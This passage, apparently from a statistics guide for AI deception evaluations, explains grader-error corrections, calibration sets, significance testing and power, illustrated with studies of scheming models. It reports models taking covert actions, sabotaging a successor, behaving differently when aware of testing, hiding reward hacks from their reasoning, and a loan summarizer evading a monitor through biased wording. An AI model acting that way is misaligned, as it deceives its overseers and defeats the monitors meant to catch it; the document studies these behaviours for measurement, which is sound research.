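Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, F is 0.0288, so the corrected rate is 0.0088 / 0.88, or exactly 1%.

If the team instead believes the specificity is 97%, it would expect false flags on up to 3% of rollouts, more than the 2.88% it observed, and the formula gives −0.14%. If it believes the specificity is 99%, the formula gives 2.1%. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore push the estimate below zero or more than double it. The sensitivity matters much less, since entering 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 1% to 1.1%.

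A negative estimate means that false flags alone could account for all the flags. Most teams would round it up to zero, but it is not evidence that the model never deceives, because it is equally compatible with a true rate of 1% combined with a slightly wrong specificity figure.

The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which flagged no defects in one batch although human reviewers confirmed 23. When F is zero, the numerator cannot be positive, whatever the error rates are.

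### How many honest rollouts the correction needs

To estimate its grader's error rates, a team needs a calibration set, a collection of rollouts with both a human label and a grader label. The human labels serve as the truth. If the set contains m₀ honest and m₁ deceptive rollouts, and the grader alone labels another n rollouts, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

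The three terms in the numerator come from the flag count, the specificity estimate and the sensitivity estimate. When R is 1%, (1 − R)² is nearly 1 and R² is 0.0001, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. The table uses the example grader, with 10,000 graded rollouts and 50 deceptive rollouts in the calibration set.

| Hand-labeled honest rollouts | Standard error of the corrected rate, in percentage points |
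|---|---|
| 100 | 1.59 |
| 500 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 |
| 25,000 | 0.22 |
| Specificity known exactly | 0.20 |

With 100 honest rollouts, the standard error is larger than the 1% rate the team wants to measure. Even if the team knew this grader's error rates exactly, the standard error would still be twice the 0.10 percentage points that a grader with no errors would give.

To narrow the 95% interval to 0.8–1.2%, the team would need about 24,000 hand-labeled honest rollouts, even if it knew F and the sensitivity exactly. Counting deception by hand in a random sample gives the same precision with about 9,500 labels, so for this grader and this rate, the team would do better to use the hand count than the corrected grader rate.

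Lee and colleagues derive when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited grader labels. At a true rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the grader's specificity must exceed about 99.3%. They checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two answers people prefer, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

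Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about the grader and, like the Agresti-Coull method, adds a few imaginary cases to each count. Suppose the grader flags 288 of 10,000 rollouts, and in the calibration set it flags 45 of 50 deceptive rollouts and 10 of 500 honest ones. The interval for the true deception rate runs from 0% to 2.3%. If the calibration set instead had 5,000 honest rollouts and the grader flagged 100 of them, the interval would narrow to 0.4% to 1.6%. The researchers simulated a weaker grader, with a specificity of 70%, and found that these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

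The bootstrap is another way to include this uncertainty. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, corrects its rates for grader error and resamples the human-labeled data together with the test results.

The choice of rollouts for the calibration set matters as well as their number. In the example, with 1,000 labels, an equal split between honest and deceptive rollouts gives a standard error of 0.73 points. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, the set would have about 15 honest rollouts for each deceptive one, which reduces the standard error to 0.55 points. But nobody knows which rollouts are deceptive before labeling them, and a team that looks for deceptive examples only among the rollouts the grader flagged will always measure a sensitivity of 100%. The honest rollouts should also come from many scenarios, because rollouts of the same scenario are correlated.

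### Combining grader labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the human labels more directly. It starts with the share of rollouts that the grader flags, then subtracts the average difference between the grader's labels and the human labels in a random sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

R = human rate + λ × (flagged share among all other rollouts − flagged share in the human-labeled sample)

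The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader. At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the grader at all, and at λ = 1 it is the same as PPI. The method uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, and this λ is close to zero when the grader is poor.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI. For yes-or-no labels, no method of this kind is more precise than PPI++, though maximum likelihood and an estimator based on the "efficient influence function" are equally precise. The table applies the paper's formulas to a true rate of 1%, with 10,000 rollouts that only the grader labels and a random sample of 1,000 that both the grader and people label.

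| Method | Standard error if specificity is 98% | Standard error if specificity is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| PPI | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 | 0.16 |

At a specificity of 98%, Rogan-Gladen and PPI both give worse estimates than the human labels alone, and PPI++ gives slightly better ones. With PPI++, the 10,000 grader labels add only as much information as about 330 more human labels would. At a specificity of 99.9%, they add as much as about 2,800 would. Improving the specificity helps far more here than choosing a better formula.

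Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The paper's simulations cover only true rates from 10% to 90%, so the table's figures for a 1% rate come from large-sample formulas. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 rollouts would contain only about ten deceptive ones, too few to rely closely on those formulas.

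Arawjo's evalstats software stabilizes λ when human labels are scarce, but it requires at least 15 of them. At a deception rate of 1%, 15 random rollouts would usually include no deception. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At a true rate of 1%, the squared correlation is 0.27 for the grader with 98% specificity and 0.81 for the one with 99.9%.

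The Rogan-Gladen correction still has one advantage over PPI. It remains valid when deception is more common in the calibration set than in the test, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Standard PPI needs a random sample of the test itself, so a team cannot use it with an existing calibration set that has extra deceptive examples.

When the grader flags few rollouts, people can read them all. In the example, reading the 288 flagged rollouts identifies the 90 real cases among them. The team can then read a random 1,000 of the 9,712 unflagged rollouts to estimate how many cases the grader missed. They would find about one missed case, which would represent nearly ten among all the unflagged rollouts. This takes 1,288 human labels and gives a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, half that of PPI++ with 1,000 random labels.

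### When a grader errs differently on different models

Calibrating a grader once and reusing the result for every model saves a great deal of labeling. It works only if the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. If a team corrects model A's rate with error rates measured on model B, the corrected rate is off by

[R × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − R) × (difference in specificity)] / (Se + Sp − 1)

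where R is A's true rate, the differences are A's value minus B's, and the denominator uses B's values. At low deception rates, the specificity dominates again. Suppose both models deceive in 1% of rollouts, and the example grader has a specificity of 98% on B but 97% on A. With B's calibration, the corrected rates are 1% for B and 2.1% for A, so A appears twice as deceptive.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader recognized only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's.

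| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared calibration increased the error and produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the correct sign but overstated the lead.

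Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. This check clearly showed a problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the shared calibration in mathematics put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were almost exactly tied. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify a shared calibration when two models have similar rates.

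### Two detector failures in one project

Grader errors can also come from faulty code or from using a grader to answer a question it wasn't built for. A team that measured scheming in 2026 had both problems. The team used a re-creation of Apollo Research's tests, in which a model works on an isolated computer for up to 20 turns. In some rollouts a memo tells the model that it is being evaluated, and in others that it is in real use. The team subtracted the rate of covert action under evaluation from the rate in real use. A positive gap would mean that the model took covert action less often when told it was being evaluated.

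Nearly all the gaps were close to zero, but OpenAI's o1 had a gap of +0.40 when its goal involved its own survival. The team almost reran the test to confirm this, but read the transcripts instead. Some scenarios began with an output file containing an empty list. The scoring program recorded a covert violation on the model's first turn, when it had only read files, because the required items were missing from the list. A violation on any turn marked the whole rollout as a violation, regardless of what the model did later.

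Of the 712 affected rollouts, 676 (95%) were false positives. After the team fixed the program, o1's gap fell from +0.40 to 0.00. The bug must have occurred more often in the real-use condition in these rollouts, because it would have canceled out of the gap if it had affected both conditions equally. Rerunning the test would have sent new rollouts through the same faulty program. A colleague found a similar fault in another scenario, where the program counted any reordering of emails as covert and gave every model a scheming rate of 100%.

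The other failure occurred in scenarios where developers plan to deploy a harmful successor. In the most informative version, the model keeps its own goal and the successor runs alongside it, so the model has no personal stake in stopping the successor. The covert-action detector reported a rate of 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which made the model look nearly indifferent.

The team then built a classifier that labeled each transcript as covert sabotage, open objection or no response. Claude Opus responded in all 60 rollouts, acting covertly in 12% and objecting openly in 88%, for example by recommending in its report that the developers not deploy the successor. The table gives the results for this version of the scenario.

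| Model | Rollouts | Any response | Response rate minus detector's rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 100% | 88 |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 79% | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 87% | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 84% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 91% | −9 |

The detector's 12% was correct as a rate of covert action, which is the relevant figure for a study of deception. It was wrong only as a measure of how often the model responded at all. Mistaking covert-action rates for response rates nearly led the team to drop Minimax-M3 as a model that did nothing, because the detector's rates for it across four versions of the scenario were 8%, 3%, 0% and 0%. The gap between the two kinds of rate also varied between models, because some objected openly and others secretly sabotaged the successor, so no single correction factor could have converted covert-action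 rates into response rates.

The team revised the classifier's instructions three times on one set of transcripts, then tested it on 35 others that had not been used before. The classifier matched the human label on all 35 (kappa = 1.00), which is still compatible with an error rate of up to 8%. Only 20 of the 35 transcripts were not covert, so it could still mislabel up to 14% of such transcripts as covert. A single annotator supplied the labels, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The set was also roughly balanced among the three labels, so its kappa does not show how the classifier would perform where covert action is rare.

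### Why human labels are not a clean standard

People who label deception often disagree. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers initially agreed on 92% of responses in the active form and 90% in the passive form, and a third resolved the disagreements. The best automatic grader matched the final labels 94% of the time. Disagreement at this level has a limited effect on the results of a benchmark where more than half the responses are deceptive, but in a test with a true rate of 1%, the disputed labels could outnumber the real cases several times over.

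Agreement also depends on the setting. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labeled 600 scenarios. Their kappa was above 0.8 in most subject areas but 0.55 for responses about education. *Lies We Can See* (2026) asked annotators to infer an imposter's intent from game logs. Kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and a language model.

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which one agent knows which of four rooms is dangerous and can warn the others or keep quiet. Three people labeled 24 of the runs, and they agreed with the automatic classifier on the broad type of behavior 91% of the time on average. The classifier labeled 3 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 49 runs (6%) as deceptive. If it disagreed with people on 9% of those 49 runs, it would disagree on four or five, which is more than the three it labeled deceptive.

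Clearer instructions can settle some disputes, but not those about what a model believed or wanted. As Smith and colleagues explain, people usually infer beliefs from goals and behavior, or goals from beliefs and behavior. If a dog wants food but ignores a full bowl, it probably doesn't know the food is there. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A chatbot's only actions are its words, so an annotator who finds two contradictory statements has no independent evidence of which one the model believes.

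One example is a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the reason, or it may only have formed a habit of describing some people more harshly, and the summary could read the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the model adapts to what the monitor can detect, which takes much more work than labeling a transcript.

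A label of "deceptive" may also depend on the assumption that the model took the scenario seriously. Researchers asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like ones they would meet in real use, and the larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. Asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers' questions may themselves have prompted this suspicion.

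These problems limit what a calibration set can correct. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so their method estimates the rate that the annotators would have reported. If annotators catch every case of deception but mislabel 1% of honest rollouts, they will report a rate of about 2% for a model that deceives in 1% of rollouts. A grader that reproduced their labels exactly would appear flawless. Adding more annotators does not help if they all make the same wrong assumption about what the model believed. When annotators can't tell what the model believed, they can mark the rollout as unclear instead of guessing. If they find 60 clear cases of deception and 60 unclear cases in 10,000 rollouts, the rate is between 0.6% and 1.2%, before accounting for sampling error.

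## When a difference between models or conditions is noise

Suppose one model deceives in 3 of 100 rollouts and a second model in none of 100. Two equally deceptive models could easily produce these counts by chance, so the difference is only weak evidence that the first model is more deceptive.

### Three cases against none

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of so uneven a split if both models deceive equally often. In that case, the three deceptive rollouts are a random selection from all 200, and the chance that all three belong to the first model is

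(100/200) × (99/199) × (98/198) = 0.123

If the two models deceive at the same rate, each of the three cases was equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all three would come from the same one is 0.25. This is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true difference. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. With 100 rollouts per model and no cases in the second, the difference is significant only if the first has at least six.

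| Cases in the first model | p-value against 0 of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.029 |

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the models are equally deceptive, so a p-value of 0.25 does not mean there is a 25% chance that they are.

Adding honest rollouts has almost no effect on the p-value. If the counts were 3 of 10,000 and 0 of 10,000, p would still be 0.25, because the test depends on how the three deceptive cases are split between the two models.

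Fisher's test is also conservative with small counts. If two models both deceive in 3% of rollouts, a comparison with 100 rollouts each gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 1% of the time, well under the nominal 5%. Less conservative alternatives such as Barnard's test can make a borderline result significant, such as five deceptive rollouts against none, but three against none is still not significant.

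### Overlapping intervals

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. The difference is almost always significant if the intervals don't overlap, but it may still be significant if they do.

If one model deceives in 50 of 1,000 rollouts and another in 30 of 1,000, their Wilson intervals overlap (3.8% to 6.5% and 2.1% to 4.3%). But Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference.

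The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both estimates had missed by a lot in opposite directions. That rarely happens. For independent samples, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping once the rates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8.

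An interval for the difference answers the question directly. With large counts, a team can go 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed difference. With small counts this has the same faults as the textbook interval for a single rate, and for 3 of 100 against 0 of 100 the second model contributes a standard error of zero. Newcombe's method avoids this by combining the two Wilson intervals. If a is the higher measured rate and b the lower,

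lower limit = (a − b) − √[(a − lower limit of a)² + (upper limit of b − b)²]

upper limit = (a − b) + √[(upper limit of a − a)² + (b − lower limit of b)²]

If one model deceives in 50 of 1,000 trials and another in 30 of 1,000, the interval for the difference in their rates runs from 0.3 to 3.8 percentage points, which excludes zero. If the counts are 3 and 0 of 100, the interval runs from −1.2 to 8.5 points, so the first model might deceive slightly less often than the second or far more often. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows how large a difference the test could have missed.

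### Pairing by scenario

These calculations treat the two sets of rollouts as unrelated, but most studies run both models on the same scenarios, and ignoring this discards information. Some scenarios lead nearly every model to deceive, and others lead none to do so. When both models face the same scenarios, a difference between their deception rates can't come from one model getting an easier set.

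McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no labels. Suppose models A and B each run once through the same 100 scenarios, and A deceives in 12 and B in 4.

| | B deceives | B is honest |
|---|---|---|
| A deceives | 3 | 9 |
| A is honest | 1 | 87 |

The 90 scenarios in which both models did the same thing don't show which one deceives more. In nine of the other ten, only A deceived. If the models were equally deceptive, each of the ten would be a coin toss, and the chance of A being the only deceiver in nine or more would be 11/1,024. Doubling this to cover both directions gives p = 0.02. Fisher's test, which does not use the pairing, compares 12 of 100 with 4 of 100 and gives p = 0.065.

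How much pairing helps depends on how often the models deceive in the same scenarios. If A and B had never deceived in the same one, the split would be 12 against 4 and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.08. Pairing does not help at all for 3 of 100 against 0 of 100, where the p-value is 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land on the same side.

With several rollouts per scenario, the team averages them first, for the reasons of clustering already explained, and then works with the difference between the two averages in each scenario. Miller shows that the standard error of the mean difference is

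√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two models' scores on the same questions. In one of Miller's invented examples, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Treated as unrelated, the scores differ by 2.5 points with an interval from 0.6 to 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to 1.2 to 3.8, at no extra cost.

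Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the choice of scenarios. The randomness in each model's tokens is independent of the other model's, so a team needs repeated rollouts to reduce it. The standard errors below are for the difference between two models, in percentage points, with 100 scenarios from the population in which one scenario in ten leads to deception half the time. They assume that both models deceive in the same scenarios and at the same rate.

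| Rollouts per scenario | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Running ten rollouts per scenario improves the precision of a comparison between two models much more than the precision of a single rate. But if a model has the same small chance of deceiving in every scenario, pairing has no shared variation to remove, so the paired and unpaired standard errors are equal.

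### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two models with true rates p₁ and p₂ and independent rollouts, the number needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 3%, the term in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0291 = 0.0766. Dividing by 0.02² gives 191.5, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,500 rollouts for each model.

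| True rates | Rollouts per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 |
| 3% and 1% | 770 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

Detecting the 2-point gap between 3% and 1% takes about half as many rollouts as detecting the one between 5% and 3%, because measured rates vary less from sample to sample when the true rates are lower. To detect a halving, the number of rollouts needed from each model is roughly 47 divided by the higher rate, so the team needs about 47 deceptive rollouts from the worse model.

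The formula is rough when one rate is zero, but an exact calculation is easy in that case. To distinguish a model that deceives in 3% of rollouts from one that never does, a team needs to see the first model deceive at least six times. An 80% chance of that requires about 260 rollouts per model.

Miller's version of the formula covers paired designs with repeated answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

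Here n is the number of scenarios, δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across scenarios of the difference between the models' elicitation probabilities. The two σ² terms are the models' average variances within scenarios, and K_A and K_B are the rollouts per scenario. When the number of questions is fixed, Miller suggests solving the formula for δ to see whether a test is worth running. In an example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

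### A tiny gap and a huge one

Suppose a report gives deception rates of 3.1% for model A, 3.3% for model B and 39% for model C. The difference between A and C is very hard to miss, but it is almost impossible to confirm that A and B differ at all.

If these were the true rates, a team would need about 120,000 independent rollouts of each model to have an 80% chance of telling A from B, and about 20 of each to have the same chance of telling A from C.

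These figures therefore don't support ranking A above B. With 1,000 rollouts each, the interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to 1.7 points, so either model could be more honest. But even a very small test would reveal Model C's higher rate, and any remaining doubts would be about the scenarios and the grading.

### Many models, many pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten deceive equally often and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 2.25 pairs will show a statistically significant difference on average. The chance of at least one such pair is around 60%. It would be 90% if the comparisons were independent, but they share models. A study that repeats the comparisons under three system prompts has 135 pairs.

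The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0011. With 100 rollouts per model, if one model has no cases, the other must have at least 11 for the difference to pass. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

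Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than some studies need. A team screening many models for a closer look may accept a few false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits that purpose because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences a study reports. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/45.

A team can also make fewer comparisons. If it only needs to know whether a new model differs from nine older ones, there are nine pairs to test, and nine cases in one model against none in the other are enough to pass the corrected threshold. The team has to choose those pairs before it sees the results. Otherwise it will tend to pick the pairs that happen to look interesting, which brings back the problem.

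The pair of models with the largest gap usually attracts the most attention. Suppose ten models all have a true deception rate of 3% and each completes 100 rollouts. The highest count will typically be about 6 and the lowest 0 or 1. An article could then correctly report that one model deceived in 6% of rollouts and another in none, and a test of that pair alone would give p = 0.03, even though both models have the same true rate. New rollouts of the two models would show whether their rates differ, because the luck that produced the first counts does not carry over to the second.

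### Small studies exaggerate the differences they find

Studies with low power miss real differences, and they also tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. Suppose two models deceive at true rates of 5% and 3%, and a team runs each 100 times. Fisher's test will detect the difference in only about 5% of such studies. With 100 rollouts per model, no gap smaller than 6 points can reach significance, so any significant result will show a gap at least three times the true one of 2 points.

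If many teams run small comparisons and mainly the significant results get published, the literature will include gaps of 6 to 10 points when the true gap is 2. This can happen even if every team does its work correctly, because a small comparison reaches significance only when the measured gap is much larger than 2 points. A later, larger study will find a much smaller gap, which can look like a failed replication or like progress in training.

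A significant result from a small study is therefore decent evidence that a difference exists but poor evidence of its size. The confidence interval helps a little. For 6 of 100 against 0 of 100, Newcombe's method gives a range of about 1 to 12 percentage points, and the lower end is closer to the true difference than the observed 6 points.

### Showing that two rates are the same

A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not find a statistically significant difference. Developers sometimes treat this as proof that there is no difference, for example when they report that a new version "shows no significant increase in deception". With 100 rollouts per version, the increase would often not be significant even if the deception rate had doubled.

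A team that wants to claim two rates are equal needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. It then tests two hypotheses, that the new version is worse than the old by at least the margin and that it is better by at least that much. If the team can reject both at the 5% level, it can say that the rates are equal to within the margin. In practice, it checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

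Suppose two models have measured rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and the equivalence margin is 1 point. With 1,000 rollouts each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.5 points. This extends beyond the margin, so the equivalence test fails and the comparison shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With 3,000 each, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9 points and the test passes. If both true rates are 3.2%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 5,300 rollouts per model, far fewer than the 120,000 needed to detect a gap of 0.2 points.

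The conclusion depends mostly on the choice of margin. Even a margin of one percentage point allows a rate of 3% to increase by a third, and a margin of 10 points would let almost any two low rates pass. As with the choice of comparisons, the team has to fix the margin in advance and explain why a difference of that size would not matter.

A developer who cares only that the new version is no worse can drop the second test and check only the upper side, which takes about 3,800 rollouts per model in the same example.

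### Covert actions before and after anti-scheming training

For some differences in deception rates, chance is easy to rule out but the cause is hard to identify. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research describe training versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions, which the researchers define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments.

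| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Detecting a drop from 13% to 0.4% takes about 60 rollouts before and 60 after. A test with 180 environments has at least three times that many, and the second model shows the same pattern, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

It is more certain that the rate fell than that it fell by a factor of about 30, as OpenAI describes. That factor depends heavily on the rate after training, and a rate of 0.4% rests on few cases. If it came from 4 covert actions in 1,000 independent rollouts, the Wilson interval for the rate after training would run from 0.16% to 1.0%, and the reduction could be from about 13 to 80 times. The absolute drop would still be between 12 and 13 percentage points.

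A second test gave a much smaller improvement. It used conversations representative of real use, where a model might, for instance, falsely claim to have fixed code. The training lowered deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the others because the method differs, and it does not fully understand why the drop was smaller.

Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may reflect models that recognize tests better. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be in an evaluation. When OpenAI edited the models' reasoning, removing thoughts about being tested increased covert actions, and inserting such thoughts decreased them. No significance test can separate better test recognition from greater honesty, because both would lower the measured rate. A comparison could also be misleading if the grader errs more often on one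 version than on the other.

### A link that vanished within environments

Awareness of testing also led to a subtler false alarm. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, from Apollo Research, analyzes pre-release tests of GPT-5. Averaged over 24 environments, GPT-5 took covert actions in 2.46% of rollouts and o3 in 5.12%.

The twofold gap is an average, and results differed widely between environments. In one environment, the model has to report measurements to an auditor, and the true values could lead regulators to shut its organization down. GPT-5 falsified the report in 3% of rollouts and o3 in none. When the instructions added that nothing but the goal mattered, GPT-5's rate rose to 21% and o3's to 1%. So o3 deceived less often than GPT-5 here, although it was more deceptive on average. About 50 rollouts per condition would be enough to detect GPT-5's increase from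 3% to 21%.

Changing one definition can also matter almost as much as changing the model. When Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of covert action for an unsolvable coding task, GPT-5's rate on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments have equal weight, this lowers GPT-5's average by 2.3 points, close to the 2.7-point gap between the two models.

The false alarm concerned the link between awareness of being tested and deception. In its first analysis, Apollo found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in rollouts where its reasoning mentioned an alignment test. This suggested that the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. With improved graders, Apollo still found the link across all 3,110 rollouts. GPT-5 showed this awareness in 14.4% of all rollouts but in only 7.2% of those with covert actions. The correlation was −0.051 (p = 0.004).

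Apollo then looked within each environment and found no significant link in most of them. An invented example with two environments and 1,000 rollouts of each shows how this can happen.

| | Covert actions in aware rollouts | Covert actions in unaware rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test, little temptation | 4 of 400 (1%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| Realistic test, strong temptation | 5 of 50 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
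| Both together | 9 of 450 (2%) | 101 of 1,550 (6.5%) |

Awareness makes no difference in either environment. In the pooled data, it appears to cut covert actions by more than two-thirds, with a p-value below 0.001, because the environment that the model recognizes as a test is also the one with little incentive to act covertly. More rollouts would lower the p-value without removing this confounding.

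Apollo no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it recognizes a test. The correlation of −0.051 is weak and accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation. It was statistically significant only because the sample was large.

In one environment, where the model can secretly break a rule, the correlation was in the opposite direction, and GPT-5 was more likely to take a covert action when it showed awareness of being tested (correlation 0.271, p < 0.001). This result passes the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.002, which corrects for the fact that, with more than 20 environments, one result could easily reach the 5% level by chance. Apollo's explanation is that the model reasons longer about the ethical conflict in rollouts where it ends up acting covertly, so it has more opportunities to mention a test.

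Awareness of being tested may still affect GPT-5's behavior. A mention of testing in the reasoning is only a rough sign of what the model has recognized, so Apollo proposes inserting or removing such thoughts directly, as in the experiments with o3 and o4-mini. Those experiments change only the thoughts and hold the environment fixed, which avoids the problem with the pooled correlation.

### One training run each

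Suppose a developer trains a model with a new method, and the model's deception rate is 2 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with the old method. With enough rollouts, the developer can be sure that these two models differ, but a second training run with the old method might also have produced a rate 2 points lower. In a comparison of the methods, each trained model counts as one observation, no matter how many rollouts it completes.

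The variation between runs can be large enough to produce a significant result on an ordinary test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned two small open-weight models on each of two harmless sets of instructions, with five random seeds per combination, and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. The models from the extreme pair of seeds mentioned earlier fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.002. If a team had used one of these seeds for an old method and the other for a new method that changed nothing, it would have reported a clear effect.

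In the same experiments, further training made the models more harmful than the originals for every combination of model and data, so one seed would have been enough to detect this effect. The effect of temperature on the models built on Llama was smaller. They were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one trained model might have concluded the opposite.

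To compare two methods properly, a developer trains several models with each and treats every model's rate as one data point. If V is the variance in true deception rates between runs of the same method, E the standard error of each model's measured rate, and m the number of runs per method, then the standard error of the difference between methods is

√[2 × (V + E²) / m]

Suppose the true rates of different runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each model completes about 1,200 rollouts, so that E, the standard error from sampling rollouts, is 0.5 points at a rate of 3%. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.6 points, so a difference of 2 points is unconvincing. Unlimited rollouts would lower that standard error only to 1.4 points, while five runs per method, with 1,200 rollouts each, would lower it to 0.7.

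Few developers can afford to train a large model five times. The rest can repeat only the last and cheapest stage of training, or estimate V from smaller models and hope it is similar for the large one. Developers who do neither can draw conclusions only about the two finished models, not about the methods used to train them. That is often enough for a decision about release, since users will be using a particular model.

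Results from within a single training run need the same care. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the effects of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google measured how often the model's reasoning failed to mention its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The share left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end.

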